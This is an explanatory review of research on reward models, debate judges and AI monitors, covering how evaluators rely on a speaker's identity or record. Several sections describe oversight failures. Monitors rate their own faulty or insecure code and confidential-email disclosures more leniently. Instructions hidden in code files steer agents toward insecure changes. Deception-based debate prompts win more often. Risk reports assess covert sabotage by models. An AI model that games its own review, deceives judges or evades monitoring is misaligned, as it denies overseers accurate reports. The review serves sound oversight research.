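The most direct evidence of the shortcut in reward models comes from video. Developers train these models on people's choices between two videos, often made by different generators. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that ignores the videos and picks whichever of the two generators usually wins against the other. It matched people's choices 77.4%, 74.1% and 78.2% of the time on three benchmarks, while VideoReward, a leading reward model, matched them 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6% of the time.

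Some generators do make better videos, so people's choices aren't wrong just because a generator's name predicts them. But a reward model can score well on these benchmarks without judging the individual videos. Of the nine reward models in the comparison, two clearly beat the name-only predictor on one benchmark, one of those two narrowly beat it on another, and none beat it on the third.

VideoReward seemed to carry over some preferences from its training data. On the third benchmark, it favoured the two generators that were in that data more than people did, and the other two less. It preferred CogVideo in 40.9% of comparisons, close to CogVideo's 44.8% win rate in the training data and well above the 28.1% that people gave it on this benchmark. With only four generators, though, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

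Li and colleagues removed the shortcut by making pairs in which both videos come from the same generator. In one kind, they cut a video into six segments and shuffled them. People always chose the original, while VideoReward chose it 60.8% of the time and six of the nine reward models chose it no more often than chance. PickScore scored highest when the generators differed (81.3%), but got only 45.0% on the shuffled videos. Because PickScore scores frames one at a time, it can't detect their order, so its failure doesn't prove that it had been recognising generators.

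The training results are more persuasive. A reward model trained on 160,000 constructed pairs, without human labels, beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on the third benchmark. Leaving out pairs of videos from different generators lowered its accuracy on three other benchmarks by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Comparing two videos from the same generator works like V0's ranking loss, because the generator's reputation is the same for both.

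Text can also identify its author. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied preference data in which one language model always supplies the better answer and another the worse. For several pairs of models, length alone was an easy clue to which model wrote an answer, and for others a simple classifier could tell the two apart by style. The paper links these clues to poor results after training and proposes weakening them by using a wider variety of models. In a related finding, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

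### Training a reward model to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, made recognising the author the goal of pretraining. Their method, POLAR, takes a passage and has one policy continue it twice, giving $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a different policy continue it once, giving $B_1$. The reward model *r* sees two continuations at a time and learns to give the pair by the same policy the higher score:

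$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(A_1,A_2) - r(A_1,B_1)\big)$$

The pretraining data came from 184 policies, 78 of which were checkpoints of a single model. The larger of the two reward models was pretrained on 3.6 trillion tokens.

This teaches the model to recognize when two texts have the same author, but not to judge whether that author is good. The second stage supplies the standard of quality. People rank three answers to a prompt, the best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst by comparing each with the reference. A POLAR score therefore measures how similar an answer is to the reference, and is useful only if the reference is good. The same answer would score differently against a different reference, so the score isn't a measure of the author's average record.

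POLAR worked well as a training reward. An 8-billion-parameter model from the InternLM family averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before training and 63.2 after training with the larger POLAR model. It reached 60.8 when POLAR's pretraining stage was left out, so that stage added about 2.4 points. It reached 59.7 with an ordinary reward model that had no reference answers. The gains included mathematics and coding, where imitating a reference's style wouldn't be enough.

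It's less clear whether the second stage removes the author as a clue. Dou and colleagues write in the main text that all three answers come from the same policy, in which case recognising the author couldn't help. But in their appendix they describe taking two answers from existing datasets and having a leading model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 write the third. If people usually ranked that model's answer first or second, the reward model could still have learned to use the author as a clue.

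### Correctness predictors that transfer between authors

An evaluator that relied only on authors' records would have little basis for judging an author it had no record of. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found predictors that do well with such authors. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether eight language models' answers to MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, were right. For comparison, they trained separate predictors, each on one model's answers, with the same total amount of data.

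| Author of the answers | AUC, predictor trained on this author | AUC, predictor trained on eight authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Each of these figures covers a single author, so an evaluator that used only the author's average would score 0.50. The general predictor matched or beat the specialised one even for the two authors it had not trained on. Accuracy would have hidden much of this, because Gemma3-27B is right on 78.8% of the questions. Always predicting "right" would therefore be 78.8% accurate, and the specialised predictor reached only 79.6%.

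Xiao and colleagues also found that the author's name helped the general predictor a little, but that most of its skill came from the question and the answer. They reduced each answer to its letter, so that the wording couldn't reveal the author, and trained the predictor with and without the name. Without it, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, and AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. The general predictor was still more accurate than the specialised one, which scored 74.5%.

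Models also had no advantage in judging their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right better than Llama3-70B did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When neither model was shown the answer, each predicted the other's success about as well as its own.

Changing the questions hurt the predictor more than changing the author did. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points instead of 2.3. Adjusting them with 5% of TriviaQA removed most of the difference.

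These results depend on the evaluator being able to check the answers. An 8-billion-parameter model has learned many of the facts that MMLU tests. When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, the general predictor still did well above chance by learning which models tend to succeed on which kinds of question. An evaluator would still have this information when its actor's work is too hard for it to check, and the actor's record may then be most of the evidence it has.

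## Debate judges and monitors that go by who speaks or acts

Researchers developed debate for work that a judge can't check alone. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long code change. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one library call. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

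The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. But how well an argument goes also depends on the debaters. Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Here $E_1$ is the player's rating and $E_2$ the opponent's. Suppose defending the truth adds 100 points to a debater's rating (an invented figure). If the debaters are equally skilled, the judge picks the right answer 64% of the time. Now suppose one debater is 200 points stronger and a coin toss decides who defends the truth. The right answer wins 85% of the time when the stronger debater defends it and 36% when the weaker one does. Overall, the judge sides with the truth in 60% of debates and with the stronger debater in 74%, so the verdicts are better evidence of which debater is stronger than of which answer is right.

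### The flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even to an equally skilled opponent. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 and called it obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, that the claim is false. But the rules of the debate require her opponent Bob to show which part of her argument is wrong.

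Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. To refute this, Bob has to choose a range that does. That amounts to factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do so efficiently. If Alice makes ten subclaims in each round and exactly one is false, Bob has a one in ten chance of guessing it, and a one in a million chance of guessing correctly six rounds in a row. Bob knows the argument has a flaw but can't find it, so the judge can't tell him from a debater with no case.

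The verdict therefore depends on whether Bob can complete the refutation, much as a rollout label depends on whether a completer can finish the solution. Barnes also saw such arguments arise in debate experiments.

An earlier protocol by some of the same researchers prevented obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For the code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. That gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge only has to examine one small point.

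### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the division into subclaims but no longer ask the second debater to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover, and Bob becomes the estimator, who only states probabilities.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
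3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which of the subclaims are true. The prover earns a reward if these new probabilities show an error in the direction it predicted.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the claim. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The reward in each round is

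$$r_k = \rho^{-k} A_k\,(M_k - \hat p_k)$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim and $A_k$ is +1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. $M_k$ is 1 if the claim follows from a set of answers drawn at random from the estimator's new distribution, and 0 otherwise. The rounds count down to *k* = 0, so when ρ is above 1 the rewards grow towards the end, where a person decides.

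In the prime-number example, Bob runs the quick test and gives Alice's claim a probability close to zero. He then says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each range a 10% chance of being the one. Alice can pick any range, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. The range she picks probably has no factor, so Bob's 10% is wrong by only 0.1. If she divides that range in the same way, the next error is at most 0.01. Bob can compete with Alice without knowing where the factor is because his probabilities accurately reflect their shared uncertainty.

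Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way, using not much more computation than the prover. The estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. Each extra subclaim multiplies that factor by eight, so the method is practical only with a few subclaims per round.

An honest prover needs a ρ-stable argument, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Changing the majority would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten subclaims that all have to be true has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks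 can add up to 10%. A protocol set for ρ = 4 may reject the second argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish correct arguments of this kind from incorrect ones.

The paper's first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The theorem also assumes that the estimator can draw on abilities like the prover's, because the estimator's strategy repeatedly consults the prover's strategy. It doesn't cover a weak estimator facing a much stronger prover.

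### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In the simpler format of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The opponent, or critic, was a second copy of the proposer and could agree or disagree. In the baseline, called consultancy, only the proposer spoke. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

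The measure was macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The last column below shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked, consultancy / debate |
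|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 were not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

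Debate could help without a large gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge. The first pairing had a smaller gap than the last but gained far more. The critic's advantage over the judge in recognising correct answers mattered more, and it was at most 0.7 points in the two pairings without gains. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so being better at checking didn't predict success by itself.

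Where debate did help, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as before. This is valuable in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to produce more like it. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in those three pairings.

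According to the paper, checking the critic's claims also helped the successful judges. The fall from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge is striking because this judge checked answers when nobody else had objected but mostly stopped checking when someone had.

However, the results can't show how much the checking contributed. In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, as would a judge that only copied the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had little to gain from either copying the critic or checking its objections. The paper acknowledges that the critic's quality and the judge's habit of checking varied together across all five pairings. A more informative test would pair a judge that doesn't check objections with a critic much better than itself.

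### People judging a debate

Human judges also respond to how someone argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built 68 debates from four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could use only facts from the story, which the judges had not read. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions were longer or added professional-sounding jargon, while others used logical fallacies or kept returning to information the judge had heard early on.

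The researchers analysed verdicts from 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the rewriting from one side to the other would therefore change a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. Each of the four techniques had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

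The experiment was biased towards finding an effect because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none of them the other way. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could reasonably give some weight. Still, the technique helped whichever side used it, including the side that was wrong.

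### Gaps in ability between judge and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well models oversee stronger ones. Models of varying strength played four games, and each received one Elo rating as overseer and another as the model trying to defeat oversight. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general ability based on people's votes between models' answers.

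In the debate game, the judge was the overseer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters work against each other and both can become more persuasive. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, capability made little difference to performance in either role. The game compares judges with debaters, so it doesn't test the problem in the earlier example, where one debater was better than the other.

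They also considered oversight in a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every link does. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, but has to oversee one that is 400 points more capable. Direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each link succeeds 76% of the time and the chain 58%. With three in between, each link succeeds 85% of the time but the chain only 52%, because more links can fail.

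Engels and colleagues estimated from their measured ratings that the best chain for debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap. Their estimates for the other three games, which included finding hidden flaws in code, ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. All four rates fell as the gap widened.

### When it is reasonable to trust the speaker

A judge that relies on a competent speaker may be making good use of limited time. Suppose a critic is right about 90% of answers, and a judge who reads them quickly is right about 70%. If their mistakes are independent and right and wrong answers are equally common, the critic is right in nearly four out of five of their disagreements (0.9 × 0.3 against 0.1 × 0.7), so the judge does best by always agreeing with the critic. Checking is worthwhile only if it makes the judge accurate enough to correct some of the critic's mistakes, and if those corrections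 are worth the effort. This makes the gpt-oss judge's behaviour look more sensible, since it checked far less once a critic had spoken and its score didn't fall.

Persuasive skill can also help the judge find the truth. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, had language models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They repeatedly kept the debating instructions that won most often and had a model write variations on them. Instructions with higher win ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (correlation 0.89). That figure comes from a run with only ten questions, and including deliberately inept instructions in the comparison may have raised it.

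The accuracy figures came from debates between two copies of the same debater, so neither had an advantage in skill. They suggest that a judge learns more from two good debaters than from two bad ones, but not that the better of two unequal debaters is more likely to be right. Reedi and colleagues assigned the sides, so a debater would defend the truth about half the time however skilled it was. By the last two generations of one run, instructions based on deception had overtaken those based on rational argument in win rating.

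Trusting the critic in the 90% example therefore makes sense only if the critic chooses its own position and states it honestly, and if its past record still applies. If the critic is right about only 60% of harder answers and the judge would be right about 70%, the judge makes its verdicts worse by continuing to agree with the critic. The judge may not notice, because it has stopped doing the checks that would reveal the change.

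A speaker's reputation also doesn't help a judge choose between two of that speaker's own statements. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen language models as judges on 650 questions, with six answers to each. Six models of clearly different strength wrote the answers in the easier version, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all of them in the harder version. Judges were about three times as inconsistent in the harder version, where they more often changed their preference when the two answers were swapped.

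We would expect this from judges that partly go by the author, but it isn't proof, because answers from a single model are also closer in quality. Human experts took 10.4 minutes to compare a pair from the harder version and 7.3 minutes for one from the easier version. The harder version is the relevant test for best-of-N either way, because all N answers usually come from one policy.

### Monitors that rate their own actions

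Coding agents often review their own changes before submitting them, so the same model is both actor and monitor. Earlier research found that language models tend to prefer their own writing, which is called self-preference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that linked self-preference to models recognising their own text and another that traced it to familiarity, since a model assigns high probability to its own wording. The preference isn't always a mistake, because a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives.

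Khullar and colleagues studied a different effect by keeping the action the same and changing only how it appeared in the conversation. They used three formats:

- In the baseline, the action appears in a new conversation, as part of the user's message.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

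A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates an action more favourably in the second or third format than in the first. All ten models tested showed the bias, though not in every setting. The tests covered code changes and computer tasks such as handling email.

The clearest results are for code changes written to fix real software issues, because automated tests can show which changes work. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a working change gets a higher rating than a faulty one.

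| Who wrote the code | New conversation | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor itself | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Another model | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The monitor ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order when it rated its own code in a new conversation, and 11 in 100 when it rated the code in the same reply. Ratings rose most for faulty code, so some faulty code became impossible to separate from sound code with any cutoff. A developer could have corrected for the rise with a higher cutoff if it had been equal for all code.

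Khullar and colleagues also led models to write insecure changes by hiding instructions in code files. In one of these tests, monitors were five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the format presented it as their own. In a simulation of a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

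#### Why the effect is strongest on fresh output

The same model could identify the faulty changes in a new conversation, with an AUC of 0.99, so misunderstanding the problem can't be the main reason it fails to see what is wrong with its code. If the second and third formats simply encouraged higher ratings, they should have the same effect on another model's code, but there the AUC stayed at 0.99. Telling the monitor that it wrote the code, or that another model did, had little effect, typically changing average ratings by less than half a point out of 10.

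Having just produced an action still has some effect on how a monitor judges it. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment in people, who tend to defend a decision because they made it. They also suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may contribute, but they haven't identified the mechanism. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. In some of the computer tasks, the bias also appeared for actions the monitor had not produced, so having just produced the action isn't necessary for it.

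The correctness of a code change, unlike a success probability, doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the higher rating is an error. Copying the action into a new conversation easily avoids the error, though it takes more compute because the monitor can't reuse the agent's earlier computation. The greater danger is that developers won't notice the problem, because they often test monitors on a fixed collection of examples from other sources. In the coding test, such a collection would have given an AUC of 0.99 for a monitor that achieves 0.89 in use. Khullar and colleagues tested mostly short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias over a long working session is still uncertain.

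### Monitors that forecast failure

Another kind of monitor learns from an agent's or robot's past runs and raises an alarm when the current run looks likely to fail. It estimates that actor's chance of success, so its estimates may not hold for another actor.

Suppose one coding agent repeats a command only when it is stuck, and 80% of its runs with repeated commands fail. A second agent routinely repeats commands to check whether a slow process has finished, and only 10% of those runs fail. A monitor trained on the first agent would learn to treat repetition as a warning sign. On the second agent, it would raise nine false alarms for every correct one, even though repeating a command is harmless for both. A warning sign that depends less on the agent's habits, such as a full disk, would probably work better across agents.

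### Low risk because of limited ability

Assessments of whether a model is dangerous can also depend on its competence. Competence gives a debate judge a reason to trust the speaker, but it gives a risk assessor a reason to worry, because a model that can carry out a harmful plan is more dangerous than one that can't, whatever either would choose to do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It based this partly on the judgment that the models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. It also inferred from the record of similar actors, in this case earlier Anthropic models, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in the new ones.

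Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They wrote the review for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They based their judgement mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers said they changed none of their conclusions.

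A calculation with invented numbers shows why a judgement based on a model's incapability doesn't apply to a more capable successor. If a model has a 5% chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries, the overall risk is 0.05%. If its successor is no more likely to try but would succeed half the time, the risk is 2.5%, or fifty times higher. Anthropic's list of its assessment's limitations includes the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

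METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a specified scope. With a limit of that kind, readers can tell when the assessment needs repeating.

By November 2026, there were signs that a limit might already have been too generous for one kind of ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A model that gets better at automating research may well get better at carrying out sabotage unnoticed, though the two abilities are different.

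## What goes wrong when the policy changes

When developers use an evaluator with a different policy from the one that produced its training labels, the error in each score has the two parts that Qiao and colleagues separated: the evaluator's prediction error and the difference between the old and new policies' chances of success. Some methods score steps under a different policy on purpose, but in the cases below the score is supposed to describe the policy in use.

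### Errors of level and errors of order

Let *e* be the total error in a score *r*, so that $r = q^{\pi_2} + e$ for the new policy π₂. The difference between the scores of two steps, *a* and *b*, is then

$$r(a) - r(b) = \big[q^{\pi_2}(a) - q^{\pi_2}(b)\big] + \big[e(a) - e(b)\big]$$

An error of level makes both scores wrong by the same amount, so the ranking is still right, however large the error is. An error of order reverses the ranking, which happens only if the errors in the two scores differ by more than the true chances do, and in the opposite direction.

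Suppose the new policy succeeds 50% of the time from step *a* and 30% from step *b*. An evaluator that scores them 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.3 too high on both, but it correctly ranks *a* first. An evaluator that scores them 0.6 and 0.7 has a smaller average error, 0.25, but it ranks *b* first.

If an evaluator's scores for all the answers to a question are too high or too low by the same amount, best-of-N still picks the same answer, even if the size of the error varies widely between questions. But the error does affect alarms and any use of a score as a probability. If a monitor raises an alarm when the score is below 0.5, and its scores are all 0.3 too high, it will miss every run whose true chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.5.

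### When the new policy is weaker

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how far three public PRMs overstate six language models' chances of success. They had each model write several solutions to a question, ran rollouts with the same model from every step to estimate its true chance of success, and compared this estimate with the PRM's score.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two PRMs that the Qwen team released after consensus filtering. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean score and the actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar scores. The second number in each ECE cell is the error after Park and colleagues' correction, described below. AIME refers to the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

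| Model being scored | MATH-500, right on one attempt | MATH-500, ECE before / after | AIME, right on one attempt | AIME, ECE before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 / 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 / 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 / 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 / 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 / 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 / 0.10 |
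| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 / 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 / 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 / 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 / 0.07 |

Nearly all the error came from scores that were too high. On MATH-500, the two weakest models had the largest errors, as we would expect if the PRM had learned stronger models' chances of success. On AIME, though, R1-Qwen-7B was the most accurate model and had the largest error. The two R1 models learned from the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and their wrong solutions may look more convincing. Prediction error on hard, unfamiliar problems could therefore matter more on AIME than the gap between policies. Park and colleagues didn't measure these two sources of error separately, which would have required rollouts from the policies used to label the PRM's training data.

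Some of these high scores may also be right as judgments of validity, which the Qwen team wanted this PRM to judge. A correct first step by Llama-3.2-1B on an AIME problem deserves a high validity score, even though the model will almost certainly fail later.

#### What an inflated score costs

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a chance *C* of at least one right answer is

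$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance. If the PRM's score is 0.5, the formula gives 5 attempts. If the true probability is 0.1, the developer needs 29, and 5 attempts produce a right answer only 41% of the time.

Park and colleagues used this formula to decide how many answers to sample for each question, up to 64, with *C* set at 99%. They took the PRM's score before the model had written anything, so the score depended only on the question and was the same for all six models. The models' success rates on MATH-500 ranged from 22.6% to 79.9%, so the same score could not be right for all of them.

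With uncorrected scores from the Qwen PRM, models made an average of about one attempt per question on MATH-500. The formula gives a single attempt only when the score is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have rated nearly every question as almost certain to be solved. Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% right this way, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With corrected scores, it got 46.2% right using 64% of the attempts, and R1-Qwen-7B got 85.7% right using 31%, close to the 86.4% it reached with all of them.

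#### Good calibration with bad rankings

The Qwen PRM chose well among finished answers despite its inflated scores. ReasonEval-7B, another of the three PRMs, had fairly well calibrated scores from the start but chose badly. When it chose among 64 answers by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, only 62.8% of its choices were right, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by R1-Qwen-7B. On AIME, none of its choices were right, compared with 14.1% for a single attempt and 26.7% for the Qwen PRM's choices.

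ReasonEval harmed one policy but raised the accuracy of another, Llama-3.2-1B, from 22.6% to 29.0% on MATH-500. ReasonEval is designed to assess redundancy as well as validity, so it may give the R1 models lower scores for repeatedly checking their work, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

### Correcting the scores for a new policy

The simplest corrections apply one rule to every score. Temperature scaling moves all the scores toward or away from 0.5, and histogram binning replaces each score with the average success rate of past cases with similar scores. These methods can correct general overconfidence. But if two steps both score 0.8 and the new policy's true chances of success are 0.7 and 0.1, any such rule gives both steps the same new score. Park and colleagues found that these methods often failed on AIME when fitted to easier problems.

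#### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues instead retrained a small part of the PRM on rollouts from the new policy. Because the labels come from the policy that will use the scores, this can reduce the error caused by the change in policy as well as ordinary prediction error. The retrained PRM can also use the content of the question and the solution, so it can correct the scores of two steps differently even if the old PRM scored them the same.

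The PRM predicts more than the average chance of success, because the average alone would leave too few attempts for many questions. Suppose the PRM can't tell apart two equally common kinds of question, one with a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other with 50%. The average is 30%, so the formula gives 9 attempts for a 95% target. On the harder kind, 9 attempts produce at least one right answer only 61% of the time.

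Quantile regression predicts a cautious value instead. Park and colleagues train the PRM to predict the 10% quantile, using a loss that penalises an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The best guess is then a number that the true chance falls below only 10% of the time. They also train it to predict the 50% and 90% quantiles, but use the 10% quantile to set the number of attempts.

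Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. If the true chance falls below the prediction with probability at most $\tilde\beta$, the success rate is at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, or about 89% for *C* = 99% and $\tilde\beta$ = 10%. The proof assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, that there is no cap on attempts, and that the evaluator always picks a right answer if there is one. The last assumption depends on how the evaluator ranks answers, which the correction wasn't meant to improve. They kept the original PRM for choosing the final answer.

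The main drawback is the number of rollouts. For the calibration data, each model wrote eight solutions to each of 500 questions and then eight completions from every step of each solution. With 20 steps per solution, that is 640,000 completions for one policy. A policy that is still in training would soon need a new set of completions.

#### Optimal transport

Quantile regression predicts each quantile separately, so the 50% quantile might come out lower than the 10% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with optimal transport, which finds the mapping from one distribution to another that moves values the least. When the values lie on a line and movement is measured by squared distance, this mapping never changes their order, so the quantiles can't cross. The paper's model learns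 the mapping from the PRM's internal representation of the question and steps, along with the new policy's rollouts. A developer can then read off any quantile without retraining.

They measured the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual chance of success. With the Qwen PRM, optimal transport lowered it by an average of 44% on MATH-500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. But their version of quantile regression trained only one layer on top of the PRM's fixed internal representation, while Park and colleagues also adjusted some weights inside the PRM. The comparison therefore doesn't show that optimal transport is better than Park and colleagues' original method. Some of the MATH-500 data had also been used for training.

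Optimal transport can't fix a PRM whose scores contain little useful information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the correction depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions. When they applied the method to ReasonEval's scores for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500, the Brier score worsened from 0.14 to 0.22.

#### Modelling the evaluator's own uncertainty

The PRM that Li and colleagues developed, BetaPRM, predicts how reliable its score is as well as the score itself. Their training labels record how many of 16 completions succeeded, and a different set of 16 could easily have given a different count. BetaPRM therefore predicts a distribution over the chance of success, with mean μ and a concentration κ that is higher when the model is more certain. The standard deviation is

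$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

Two steps could both score 0.8, one with κ = 3 and the other with κ = 99. Their standard deviations would be 0.20 and 0.04, so a developer might sample more completions after the first step and trust the second step's score. Li and colleagues used this to stop sampling once one answer was reliably ahead, which generated up to a third less text than always sampling 16 answers.

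This uncertainty is about the policy that generated the labels, so it addresses only the first part of the error. More rollouts from a strong actor would reduce BetaPRM's uncertainty about that actor's chances of success, but wouldn't bring its score closer to a weak actor's chances.

#### BayesianPRM

Qiao and colleagues try to address both parts with BayesianPRM, which combines 20 scorers that share one language model. For each partial solution, a small network estimates which scorers are most reliable and weights them accordingly. A second adjustment then shifts weight towards the lower scores. If scorer *m* has weight $\alpha_m$ and gives the score $r_m$, its new weight is proportional to

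$$\alpha_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta}$$

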